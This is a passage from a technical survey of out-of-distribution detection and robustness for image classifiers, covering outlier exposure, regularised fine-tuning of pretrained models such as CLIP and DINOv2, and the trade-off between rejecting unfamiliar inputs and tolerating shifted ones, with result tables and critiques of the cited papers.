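GEODE clearly improved the energy score, but outlier exposure was better with both MSP and energy. Combining the two did best with all three detectors. Part of GEODE's gain may come from longer training, since Abrahao trained it for at least 200 passes over the data, while the figures for ordinary training are identical to those Zhang and colleagues obtained with 100. GEODE isn't clearly better than earlier methods that use no outliers, as one of them, LogitNorm, reached 92.33% with MSP in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Results for the same method can also differ greatly between papers. MixOE with MSP reached 95.6% in Abrahao's tests and 88.7% in Zhang and colleagues'.

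The PFS result shows how much the success of outlier training can depend on the detector. Suppose the last layer ignores a third feature. An outlier at (0, 0, 5) then gets equal logits, which helps MSP and energy flag it. Abrahao attributes the failure of nearest-neighbour distance to the outliers lying at a right angle to all familiar features, which puts them about equally far from every class. This explanation is incomplete, because such outliers should be easy to flag if familiar pictures lie close to their own class. An AUROC of 14% means the unfamiliar pictures usually lay closer to the training examples than the familiar test pictures did.

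GEODE's benefit nearly disappeared on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, when GEODE and ordinary training both ran for 400 passes, GEODE raised AUROC by at most 0.2 points with MSP, energy or nearest-neighbour distance. Extending ordinary training from 100 to 400 passes raised MSP's AUROC by about 1.4 points. On ImageNet-200, GEODE lowered MSP's AUROC from 83.3% to 82.3% on near-OOD inputs and from 90.1% to 89.2% on far-OOD inputs. Abrahao suggests that the features of each class cluster less tightly when there are 200 classes, so the method's assumptions hold less well.

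### Transfer to new kinds of outlier

The training is useful only if it works on kinds of unfamiliar input that it didn't include. Abrahao's results for CIFAR-100 suggest that a network may instead learn to recognise the style of a dataset, even when the training and test outliers share no classes. The table gives AUROC with MSP.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.56% | 80.86% |
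| 597 ImageNet classes | 77.38% | 99.92% |
| Places365 | 75.05% | 95.20% |

All of the near-OOD gain came from Tiny ImageNet. Detection of CIFAR-10, whose pictures come from the same source as CIFAR-100's, got slightly worse. Abrahao attributes the near-perfect score on Tiny ImageNet to the style it shares with the ImageNet outliers. Shared style can't be the whole explanation, because outliers from Places365, a separate collection of scenes, still gave 95%. The network may have learned to flag anything that doesn't look like a CIFAR picture. This would help with most other datasets but not with new classes from the same source.

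Outlier exposure improves detection of some inputs that are very different from the training outliers. Training on ImageNet objects raised the average far-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 by more than five points, although those test sets contain digits, textures and scenes. When Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated this training in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, detection improved for most of the sets but not for MNIST's handwritten digits.

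Wang and colleagues computed the average distance in feature space between each test outlier and its nearest training outliers, and found that detection got worse as this distance grew. A second measure of distance gave the same result. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised MSP's average AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. Outlier exposure with YFCC15M, a much larger collection of photographs, did no better than with the random images.

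Outlier exposure did worse still when Wang and colleagues used larger images and harder test classes. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and three fine-grained datasets, and used the largest logit as the detector score. Each cell gives AUROC for two groups of unseen classes, an easy group and a hard group that is more like the familiar classes.

| Familiar data | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
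|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.28% / 75.05% | 82.42% / 75.58% | 79.37% / 72.55% |
| Bird species | 88.29% / 79.33% | 79.16% / 73.83% | 75.19% / 70.28% |
| Car models | 94.03% / 82.24% | 91.02% / 78.69% | 84.03% / 71.34% |
| Aircraft models | 90.65% / 82.55% | 88.38% / 79.19% | 74.20% / 66.63% |

Outliers from Places helped on ImageNet, but every other combination was worse than ordinary training. If outliers have to resemble the test inputs, that could explain the fine-grained results, because photographs of scenery contain little that separates one bird species from another. It doesn't explain why detection got so much worse than with no outliers. The outliers may have included familiar objects. A general collection such as YFCC15M is likely to contain birds, cars and aircraft, and unless someone removes them, the network learns to be uncertain about pictures it should accept.

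### An added class for unfamiliar inputs

Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the classifier to assign them equal probabilities on outliers. Alternatively, the classifier can have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and be trained on outliers with that label, using ordinary cross-entropy. A cat-and-dog classifier would then have a third output, "anything else", whose probability could serve as the detector score.

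Li and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 and a few classes from CIFAR-100. The familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. They then gave the network pictures from the remaining classes. They estimated how similar each new class was to the training classes by comparing the class names using BERT, a language model that represents words as vectors.

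The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network only had to separate four kinds of object, and fur would have been a good sign of a porcupine because neither cups nor skyscrapers have any. The training examples of unfamiliar inputs included no furry animals.

This is an extreme case, with only two kinds of training outlier. Including other furry animals might have taught the network to reject hamsters, and OpenOOD's outlier set is far more varied, with 597 classes. Li and colleagues use the experiment in a wider argument against detectors built on classifiers (see "Whether unfamiliar inputs are flagged reliably"). Training with outliers is difficult in practice because the most useful examples lie close to the familiar classes, and a classifier with hundreds of varied classes needs such examples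 near each one.

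## Regularised fine-tuning of pretrained models

Many classifiers now start from a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of pictures. CLIP learned to match pictures from the web with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures without labels. Such a network already has useful features for dogs, sketches of dogs and aeroplanes. Fine-tuning, continuing to train the network on a new task, can improve accuracy on that task but damage these features. Regularisation at this stage is therefore meant to preserve what the network learned in pretraining.

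### Feature distortion

Linear probing keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a new output layer. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, used a two-layer linear network to show how full fine-tuning can reduce tolerance:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns the input x into features, and the output layer v turns the features into a prediction. With squared loss, the slope of the loss with respect to B for a training example (x, y) is

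2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

Each update therefore changes B by a multiple of v xᵀ. This changes the features of another input u by a multiple of v(x·u), which is zero if u is orthogonal to x. Fine-tuning changes features only along input directions that appear in the training data, but the new output layer applies to all directions.

Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new output layer starts at v = 0. In every training example, x₂ = 0. Linear probing raises v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ but not b₂. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1, so v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The network is right on the training examples, but its answer for (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early wouldn't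 help, because v is lower earlier in training.

The remedy is to train only the output layer first (linear probing) and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, linear probing brings v to 1 and the loss to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, although linear probing alone would be enough in that case. Their evidence for imperfect features, which full fine-tuning can improve, is experimental.

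The table gives average accuracy on familiar test sets and on ten shifted ones, which included sketches, paintings and satellite images from other continents.

| Training | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely reproduce the original data. It could also outperform linear probing when the pretrained features were weaker. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

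They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on a dataset of animal pictures. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the linear example, where some features do not move at all. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001, so the method may help mainly by keeping all the features close to their pretrained values.

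### L2-SP

A penalty can keep the weights close to their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning. L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", adds the following to the loss:

(β₁/2)|w − w⁰|² + (β₂/2)|u|²

Here w stands for the weights copied from the pretrained network, w⁰ for their original values and u for the weights of new layers. *Transfer Learning in Spatial-Temporal Forecasting of the Solar Magnetic Field* (2019) describes the penalty as a compromise between freezing the copied weights and using them only as a starting point.

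Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero instead. Suppose a weight is 2 after pretraining, and the loss on the new task is (h/2)(w − 3)². With h and the penalty strength both equal to 1, L2-SP gives 2.5, while weight decay gives 1.5. If the new loss does not depend on this weight at all (h = 0), L2-SP leaves it at 2, but weight decay shrinks it to zero, even though it might still have been useful for shifted pictures.

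*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) found L2-SP much more effective than ordinary weight decay for fine-tuning, and useful even with early stopping. A version that used Fisher information to set a separate penalty strength for each weight did not improve accuracy on the new task. These findings concern accuracy on the new task, so they are little evidence of how well a model tolerates small input shifts or rejects out-of-distribution inputs.

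### Weight averaging

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tunes the network as usual and then averages its weights θ¹ with the original weights θ⁰:

θ = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθ¹

If fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. The table shows invented logits for dog and cat, with α = 0.5.

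| Picture | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1, 2 | 5, 1 | 3, 1.5 |
| Sketch of a dog | 4, 1 | 1, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 |

Each model mislabels one picture, but the average labels both correctly because the correct model has the larger lead on each picture. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, where the original model had larger leads on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model had larger leads on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

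Averaging the weights of every layer is riskier. Two networks that compute vbx, one with v = b = 1 and the other with v = b = −1, both output x, but their average has v = b = 0 and outputs zero for every input. Averaging usually fails in this way for networks trained separately from random weights. It worked when one network was fine-tuned from the other, though Wortsman and colleagues do not fully explain why.

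They tested the method on a large CLIP model and five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of first and third models, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was the most accurate on both kinds of data and took no more computation to run than a single model. Wortsman and colleagues also tried an L2-SP-style penalty on a smaller CLIP model, but no penalty strength matched averaging's best trade-off.

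Averaging also makes tuning easier. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on shifted data differed by up to 8 points, so ImageNet validation could not identify the better rate for shifted data. With averaging, a mixing coefficient of α = 0.5 was close to the best value in many experiments, so a trainer can use it without shifted data.

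These experiments measured accuracy, not rejection of unfamiliar inputs. WiSE-FT has no term that separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, so any improvement in rejection would be a side effect.

The same idea has since spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on mathematics and averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint to combine the early model's varied answers with the late model's higher first-attempt accuracy.

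### Adapters and prompts

Another way to protect pretrained weights is to freeze them and train a small number of new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix:

W = W⁰ + AC

If W⁰ is 768 × 768 and the rank is 32, A is 768 × 32 and C is 32 × 768, so training adjusts 49,152 numbers instead of 589,824. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for finding manipulated parts of pictures. With 5,123 training pictures, full fine-tuning of a small DINOv3 network was unstable and reached an average F1 score of 0.221, compared with 0.350 for LoRA. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The paper suggests that full fine-tuning may overwrite pretrained knowledge when data are scarce.

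CLIP can be adapted with an even smaller change. It has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and it compares a picture with a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". If s_k is the cosine similarity between the picture's features and the prompt for class k, the class probabilities are the softmax of s_k/τ, where τ is a temperature. CLIP can therefore classify pictures using only the class names, which is called zero-shot classification. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors and keeps both encoders frozen. CoCoOp adjusts these vectors for each picture. Tip-Adapter stores the features of a few training pictures per class and raises a class's score when a new picture resembles them. Its variant Tip-Adapter-F fine-tunes the stored features.

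In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li (2023) tested how these methods affect rejection. They compared MSP at CLIP's usual temperature (τ = 0.01) with maximum similarity, which is the largest s_k, and maximum concept matching (MCM), which is the largest probability at a much higher temperature, often τ = 1.

The temperature matters when two familiar classes look alike. Suppose the classes are beagle, foxhound and cat.

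| Picture | Similarities | MSP | Maximum similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.30, 0.29, 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.351 |
| Aeroplane | 0.22, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.346 |

Under MSP, the aeroplane looks more familiar than the beagle because the beagle also resembles a foxhound. The other two scores rank the pictures correctly. At τ = 1, MCM depends mostly on how far the largest similarity is above the average, so one other class with a high similarity affects it less.

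Ming and Li fine-tuned CLIP on 16 pictures per class from Caltech-101, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects. The out-of-distribution pictures showed scenes, textures, plants and animals.

| Model | FPR95, maximum similarity | FPR95, MCM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 38.0% | 15.3% | 92.9% |
| Tip-Adapter | 13.9% | 6.2% | 95.0% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 14.8% | 6.1% | 95.7% |
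| CoOp | 8.4% | 6.4% | 95.3% |
| CoCoOp | 5.9% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

All four methods improved rejection and accuracy. However, switching the detector from maximum similarity to MCM cut FPR95 by almost 23 points without training. Training a new output layer on the same few pictures worked less well, giving an FPR95 of 14% for MSP and 21% for energy. Ming and Li attribute this mainly to overfitting.

Prompt learning moved the features by only a few degrees, which brought familiar pictures closer to their class prompts and moved unfamiliar ones farther away. The tests did not measure tolerance to small input shifts. Most of the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the familiar ones, and when the familiar classes were car models or pet breeds, CLIP with maximum similarity as the score already had an FPR95 below 0.1% without fine-tuning.

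### LoCoOp

CoOp trains a class prompt to match whole pictures, so the prompt for "dog" may also come to match the grass behind the dogs. An unfamiliar picture with grass could then get a high score. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, use these backgrounds as training outliers. For each training picture, the method

1. divides CLIP's feature map into 14 × 14 regions and computes class probabilities for each region;
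2. treats a region as background if the correct class is not among its 200 most likely classes, out of ImageNet's 1,000; and
3. trains the prompts to be uncertain about these regions.

The loss is

Loss = L_CoOp − λH(p_background)

where L_CoOp is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and H is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. This is the same target as in outlier exposure, but the outliers come from the familiar pictures, so there is no need to collect others. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as CoOp.

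The table gives average results on ImageNet with 16 pictures per class for CoOp and LoCoOp. GL-MCM is the MCM score plus the highest score from any single region. NPOS, the method from the previous section that creates outliers in feature space, fine-tuned CLIP on all of ImageNet.

| Training | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, GL-MCM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 35.5% | 67.0% |
| NPOS | 42.2% | 36.9% | 79.4% |
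| CoOp | 36.8% | 30.7% | 72.1% |
| LoCoOp | 34.0% | 28.7% | 71.7% |

LoCoOp improved rejection by two to three points over CoOp but lost 0.4 points of accuracy. Miyai and colleagues suggest that backgrounds such as grass also help the classifier recognise dogs. NPOS was the most accurate but hardly better at rejection than CLIP without fine-tuning. The original NPOS paper, however, reported a lower FPR95 of 37.9% with MCM. With only one training picture per class, CoOp's FPR95 under MCM (44.8%) was slightly worse than that of CLIP without fine-tuning, while LoCoOp's was better (40.2%).

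### CRoFT and ΔEnergy

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CRoFT*, aim to improve tolerance and rejection together. They add a linear layer after each of CLIP's encoders and train only these two adapters. The loss is

Loss = CE(z) + λ₁L_c + λ₂[G(z) + G(z′)]

where z is the features of a training picture and z′ is an artificial shifted version. A small generator makes z′ as different from z as possible while keeping its label recognisable, and L_c trains the adapters to classify it correctly. The last term penalises the squared slope of the energy:

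G = |∇_θ log Σ exp(s_k)|²

This slope is with respect to the adapter weights θ, whereas the energy-slope penalty described earlier uses the slope with respect to the pixels. Zhu and colleagues argue that a small G keeps the curvature of the classification loss similar on familiar and shifted data, which would limit the loss of accuracy. But their bound also assumes that a curvature term is small, and a small slope does not guarantee this. For example, θ² has a slope of zero at θ = 0 but a curvature of 2.

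In their main experiment, 400 ImageNet classes were familiar and the other 600 unfamiliar. The table shows results with 16 training pictures per class and energy as the detector score. The shifted pictures came from four variants of ImageNet.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 78.2% | 58.4% | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| CoOp | 82.3% | 61.3% | 77.8% | 73.4% |
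| CoCoOp | 81.6% | 62.8% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 82.3% | 62.5% | 71.7% | 82.9% |
| CRoFT | 82.5% | 62.9% | 87.2% | 52.0% |

CRoFT greatly improved rejection and was about as tolerant as the best of the other methods. Tip-Adapter-F improved tolerance but made rejection worse, and its AUROC fell further, to 68.1%, with 32 pictures per class. In Ming and Li's results, however, Tip-Adapter-F clearly improved rejection. The disagreement could be because the unfamiliar classes here were much closer to the familiar ones, or because the detector was different.

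Comparing methods by energy score also favours CRoFT, because CRoFT trains on that score directly. In a second experiment, the familiar pictures came in several visual styles and the unfamiliar ones came from other datasets. CLIP's average FPR95 was 61.5% with energy and 52.2% with nearest-neighbour distance. CRoFT reached 40.0% with the better of the two scores, which was 12 points lower than CLIP with nearest-neighbour distance and 21 points lower than CLIP with energy. CRoFT also raised accuracy on shifted pictures, from 96.1% to 97.3% on one collection and from 76.3% to 80.2% on another.

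Removing parts of CRoFT modestly reduced its tolerance of input shifts. With 32 pictures per class, accuracy on shifted pictures fell from 63.1% to 62.8% without the energy penalty and to 62.2% without L_c.

*ΔEnergy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a successor by several of the same researchers, introduces a detector score that measures how much a picture's energy rises when its largest similarity is set to zero. The rise should be larger for familiar pictures, whose largest similarity is higher. The researchers also train prompts so that hiding part of a picture's features changes the energy less, which is meant to help with both aims. They report AUROC gains of 10% to 25% over recent methods on difficult benchmarks.

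The theory supports less than these results suggest. One theorem is that ΔEnergy ranks a familiar picture above an unfamiliar one if the familiar picture has the higher maximum similarity, but maximum similarity alone already ranks such a pair correctly. The ranking also depends on the temperature τ. Changing only the maximum similarity at τ = 0.01 gives a ΔEnergy of 1.3 for the beagle in the earlier example and 4.7 for the aeroplane, which is the wrong order, but the order is right at τ = 1.

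### CLIP and DINOv2 without full fine-tuning

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe on DINOv2 with a classifier trained only on ImageNet. All three used vision transformers of the same size, and the researchers scored inputs by MSP and by the largest logit. CLIP was much better than the ImageNet classifier at detecting far-OOD inputs in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but its near-OOD results were mixed. The DINOv2 probe beat the ImageNet classifier in every detection test and also classified in-distribution images more accurately.

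Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that DINOv2 performs well without fine-tuning. With ImageNet as the familiar data, nearest-neighbour distance on its frozen features gave an average FPR95 of 29.3% on four unfamiliar datasets. A model similar to CLIP reached 54.2% with the best of four scores. On two sets chosen to be harder, ImageNet-O and NINCO, the figures were 8.9% and 77.2%. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 keeps more visual detail than models trained on captions, which describe only the picture as a whole.

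Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 on ImageNet made out-of-distribution detection worse on three of the first four datasets. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose replacing the last block with several copies, each specialising in a group of similar classes. They also adjust mixup for each class, since strong blending can blur the boundary of a class that the pretrained features already separate well. They report large improvements over their baselines.

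### Unfamiliar classes in the pretraining data

Ming and Li define an unfamiliar input by the classes of the new task rather than by the pretraining data. A picture of an aeroplane is therefore unfamiliar to a cat-and-dog classifier built on CLIP, even though CLIP was probably trained on many captioned pictures of aeroplanes. This definition suits an operator who only wants to know whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.

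Pretraining on web images also makes comparisons with other classifiers uneven. OpenOOD v1.5 forbids training outliers from sharing classes with test outliers, but this rule is hard to apply to millions of web images. Zhang and colleagues list CLIP and DINOv2 as exceptions to their usual practice of training only on in-distribution images.

The overlap can even include labels. Some of the 54 models that Li and colleagues evaluated were trained on ImageNet-21K before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The unfamiliar classes in SSB-hard also come from ImageNet-21K, so these models may already have learned to label them. If so, a good score on SSB-hard would show that a model can separate two groups of classes it was trained on, which is easier than rejecting a kind of object absent from its training data. Larger pretrained models still make errors, as "Whether unfamiliar inputs are flagged reliably"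 describes, and this overlap could hide some of them.

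## Conflict between tolerating shifts and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about pictures of unfamiliar things. A network that can't tell an unfamiliar object from a familiar one behind heavy noise may become uncertain about both, and then mislabel noisy pictures it used to label correctly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma" in *The Best of Both Worlds*, and argue that many leading detection methods improve rejection of unfamiliar inputs but reduce tolerance of shifts.

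### A lower bound on the loss under shift

The argument starts with a theorem about detectors that use MSP. Let L be the outlier exposure loss on unfamiliar test pictures. With K classes, its minimum is log K, which a network reaches by giving every class the same probability. The theorem is

loss on shifted pictures ≥ C − √2 E[√(L − log K)] − 2d

The left side is the average cross-entropy loss on shifted familiar pictures, such as noisy images of dogs, and C is a constant. As L falls towards log K, the square root shrinks and the lower bound rises.

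The quantity d measures how differently networks of the same design can treat shifted and unfamiliar pictures. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of such networks, between how much their predictions disagree on shifted pictures and how much they disagree on unfamiliar ones, with the second subtracted from the first. It is 0 if the two kinds of picture are indistinguishable, and close to 1 if a flexible network can separate them perfectly.

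The proof uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.37 away from equal probabilities. The steps are:

1. The loss on a shifted picture is at least twice the distance between the prediction and the correct label, minus one.
2. The correct label is itself 1 − 1/K away from equal probabilities. A prediction close to equal probabilities is therefore far from the label.
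3. On average, predictions for shifted pictures can be farther from equal probabilities than those for unfamiliar pictures by at most d, plus a constant. The constant is zero if some network of this design gives equal probabilities for every picture.
4. A low L keeps the predictions for unfamiliar pictures close to equal probabilities.

If every picture has one correct label and the constant in step 3 is zero, C is 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes. The table gives the resulting bound, assuming that L is the same for every unfamiliar picture.

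| L − log K | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Cross-entropy is never negative, so the bound is vacuous wherever the table shows zero or less. With ten classes, that includes every d of 0.4 or more.

A d of 0.4 doesn't require a good detector. Suppose some network of this design could accept 80% of the shifted pictures and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Two flexible networks could then agree on every picture this detector rejects and disagree on every picture it accepts. They would disagree on 80% of the shifted pictures and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, which gives d = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

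Zhang and colleagues defend a small d by pointing out that unfamiliar inputs are very diverse and that some closely resemble familiar ones. This is reasonable for near-OOD inputs, but their CIFAR tests use house numbers, textures and scenes as the unfamiliar inputs. A suitable network could probably distinguish these from noisy pictures of animals and vehicles. The theorem therefore probably doesn't explain the results of those tests, although the intuition behind it still might. Ordinary outlier exposure includes no noisy familiar pictures, so it doesn't train the network to treat them differently from outliers.

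The theorem also concerns loss, not accuracy. A ten-class network that assigned a probability of 11% to the correct class and 9.9% to each of the others would have a high loss of 2.2 but would label every picture correctly. With probabilities this close, though, a small further change can put another class ahead.

For detectors that use the energy score, Zhang and colleagues offer a less formal argument. The energy-margin penalty lowers an outlier's largest logit the most, so they expect predictions on outliers to become more uncertain too. In the earlier aeroplane example, the penalty lowered MSP from 0.94 to 0.64, which is still far from equal probabilities. On shifted pictures, the increase in uncertainty they measured depended on the training outliers. With a shrunken copy of ImageNet as the outliers, energy-margin training raised the average entropy of a CIFAR-10 network's predictions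 from 0.11 to 1.05, out of a possible 2.30. With the 597 ImageNet classes that OpenOOD v1.5 uses as training outliers, it rose only to 0.14.

### CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise

To measure the conflict, Zhang and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different outlier losses, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an ordinary network. They tested how accurately the networks classified CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and how well they rejected inputs from six unfamiliar datasets. POEM, one of the methods in the table, selects outliers close to the boundary of the familiar classes. The ordinary network and outlier exposure use MSP as the detector score.

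| Training | Noisy accuracy, all ImageNet classes | FPR95, all ImageNet classes | Noisy accuracy, 597 classes | FPR95, 597 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no outliers | 87.35% | 41.96% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| Energy margin | 79.03% | 3.61% | 83.67% | 19.36% |
| POEM | 78.89% | 3.32% | 83.17% | 24.34% |

With all ImageNet classes used as outliers, outlier exposure (which Zhang and colleagues call entropy regularisation) cut FPR95 by 35 points but also lowered accuracy under noise by almost 15 points. Clean accuracy fell only from 96.11% to 96.04%, so an operator who checked clean accuracy alone would have missed the drop under noise.

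The choice of outliers probably exaggerates the conflict. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, as well as cats, birds and trucks, and CIFAR-10 has classes for all four. Zhang and colleagues say that training outliers should share no classes with the familiar data, but they describe the ImageNet set as containing all 1,000 classes. If nobody removed the overlap, the network learned to be uncertain about familiar objects when the images came from a different dataset, which is close to training it not to tolerate covariate shift.

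With outliers from OpenOOD's 597 classes, which exclude the overlap, outlier exposure caused a drop of 7 points instead of 15. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-100 the drop was about 10 points with either set of outliers.

The rejection figures may also overstate how well all these methods reject unfamiliar inputs. Two of the six unfamiliar datasets consist of resized pictures, and the large outlier set consists of shrunken ones, so the network could have learned to recognise traces of resizing. None of the six is a near-OOD set.

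Outlier exposure with all ImageNet classes raised the average error over the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 23.6% to 32.4%, but the effect varied greatly with the type of corruption. Error rose from 42% to 82% under glass blur and from 44% to 71% under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. It hardly changed under motion blur (19.3% to 20.0%) or brightness changes (5.1% to 5.8%), and fell slightly under contrast changes.

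Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of each penalty, with all ImageNet classes as outliers.

| Outlier exposure strength | Noisy error | FPR95 | Energy-margin strength | Noisy error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% | 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% | 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% | 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% | 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
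| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% | 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

At a strength of zero, the sweep's error is 9.55%, but the baseline error in the main comparison is 12.65% (87.35% accuracy). Zhang and colleagues describe the settings as the same and don't explain the difference. Chance is unlikely to account for it, because the main baseline's standard deviation over five runs was only 0.6 points. The model trained at a strength of zero may still have had extra training passes on familiar pictures, which the main baseline did not have. At the other end of the sweep, a strength of 0.5, outlier exposure had an error of 18.5%, compared with 27.4% at the same strength in the main comparison. The sweep is therefore better for comparing strengths than for judging how much outlier exposure raises the error.

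Very weak penalties gave most of the benefit. The weakest outlier exposure cut FPR95 by 27 points and added 4 points of error. Making it a thousand times stronger cut FPR95 by only 3 more points and added 5 more points of error. The weakest energy penalty improved rejection by 6 points without reducing accuracy. The main comparison used the strengths from the original implementations, which were far above the range where rejection improved much more than accuracy fell.

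### ImageNet-200 and other natural shifts

The conflict almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 and used ImageNet's other 800 classes as outliers. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy under noise from 74.84% to 74.75%, well within the variation between runs. On the 200-class version of ImageNet-C, the average error fell slightly, from 57.9% to 57.1%.

Rejection also improved much less than on CIFAR-10. FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 53.6%, which is still worse than the 51.9% of an ordinary network with the energy score. Energy-margin training lowered noisy accuracy to 73.3% and raised FPR95 to 59.7%. Because rejection improved so little on this dataset, the stable accuracy is weak evidence that large improvements in rejection would also leave accuracy intact.

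Using a different network and different shifts, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points across three shifted test sets, averaged over three runs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with the one from their outlier exposure experiment that failed to improve detection of MNIST. The test sets were CIFAR-10-C and two sets of ordinary photographs, STL-10 and CINIC-10, without the one STL-10 class that CIFAR-10 lacks. The outliers used in training came from OpenOOD's 597 classes.

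Part of this loss may arise because the outliers came from ImageNet, as do the photographs in STL-10 and a large part of CINIC-10. A network that learns to be uncertain about anything in the style of ImageNet would also be uncertain about an ImageNet photograph of a truck. This would not explain the drop on CIFAR-10-C, whose images come from CIFAR-10 itself.

### SCONE

One response is to look for an acceptable compromise. SCONE, which Bai, Canal and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on labelled familiar pictures and an unlabelled mix of clean familiar, shifted familiar and unfamiliar pictures collected while the classifier is in use. An earlier method, WOODS, pushes as many unlabelled pictures as it can to the unfamiliar side of a boundary, while keeping the labelled ones on the familiar side and correctly classified. SCONE adds a margin, so labelled pictures have to lie well inside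 the familiar side.

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and a picture with a negative score counts as familiar. Without a margin, a clean picture of a dog could score −0.1. If noise adds 0.5, the noisy picture scores 0.4 and counts as unfamiliar. With a margin of 1, the clean picture scores −1 or less, so the noisy picture scores −0.5 or less and still counts as familiar.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SCONE reached 78.8% accuracy under noise and an FPR95 of 7.0% with all ImageNet classes as outliers. WOODS was slightly more accurate, at 80.1%, with a similar FPR95 of 7.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SCONE, because they left out of its training data the shifted pictures that its margin is meant to protect, to match the other methods. On CIFAR-100, SCONE was about as accurate under noise as ordinary training (56.7% against 56.0%), but its FPR95 was much higher, at 47.6%.

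### Decoupled Uncertainty Learning

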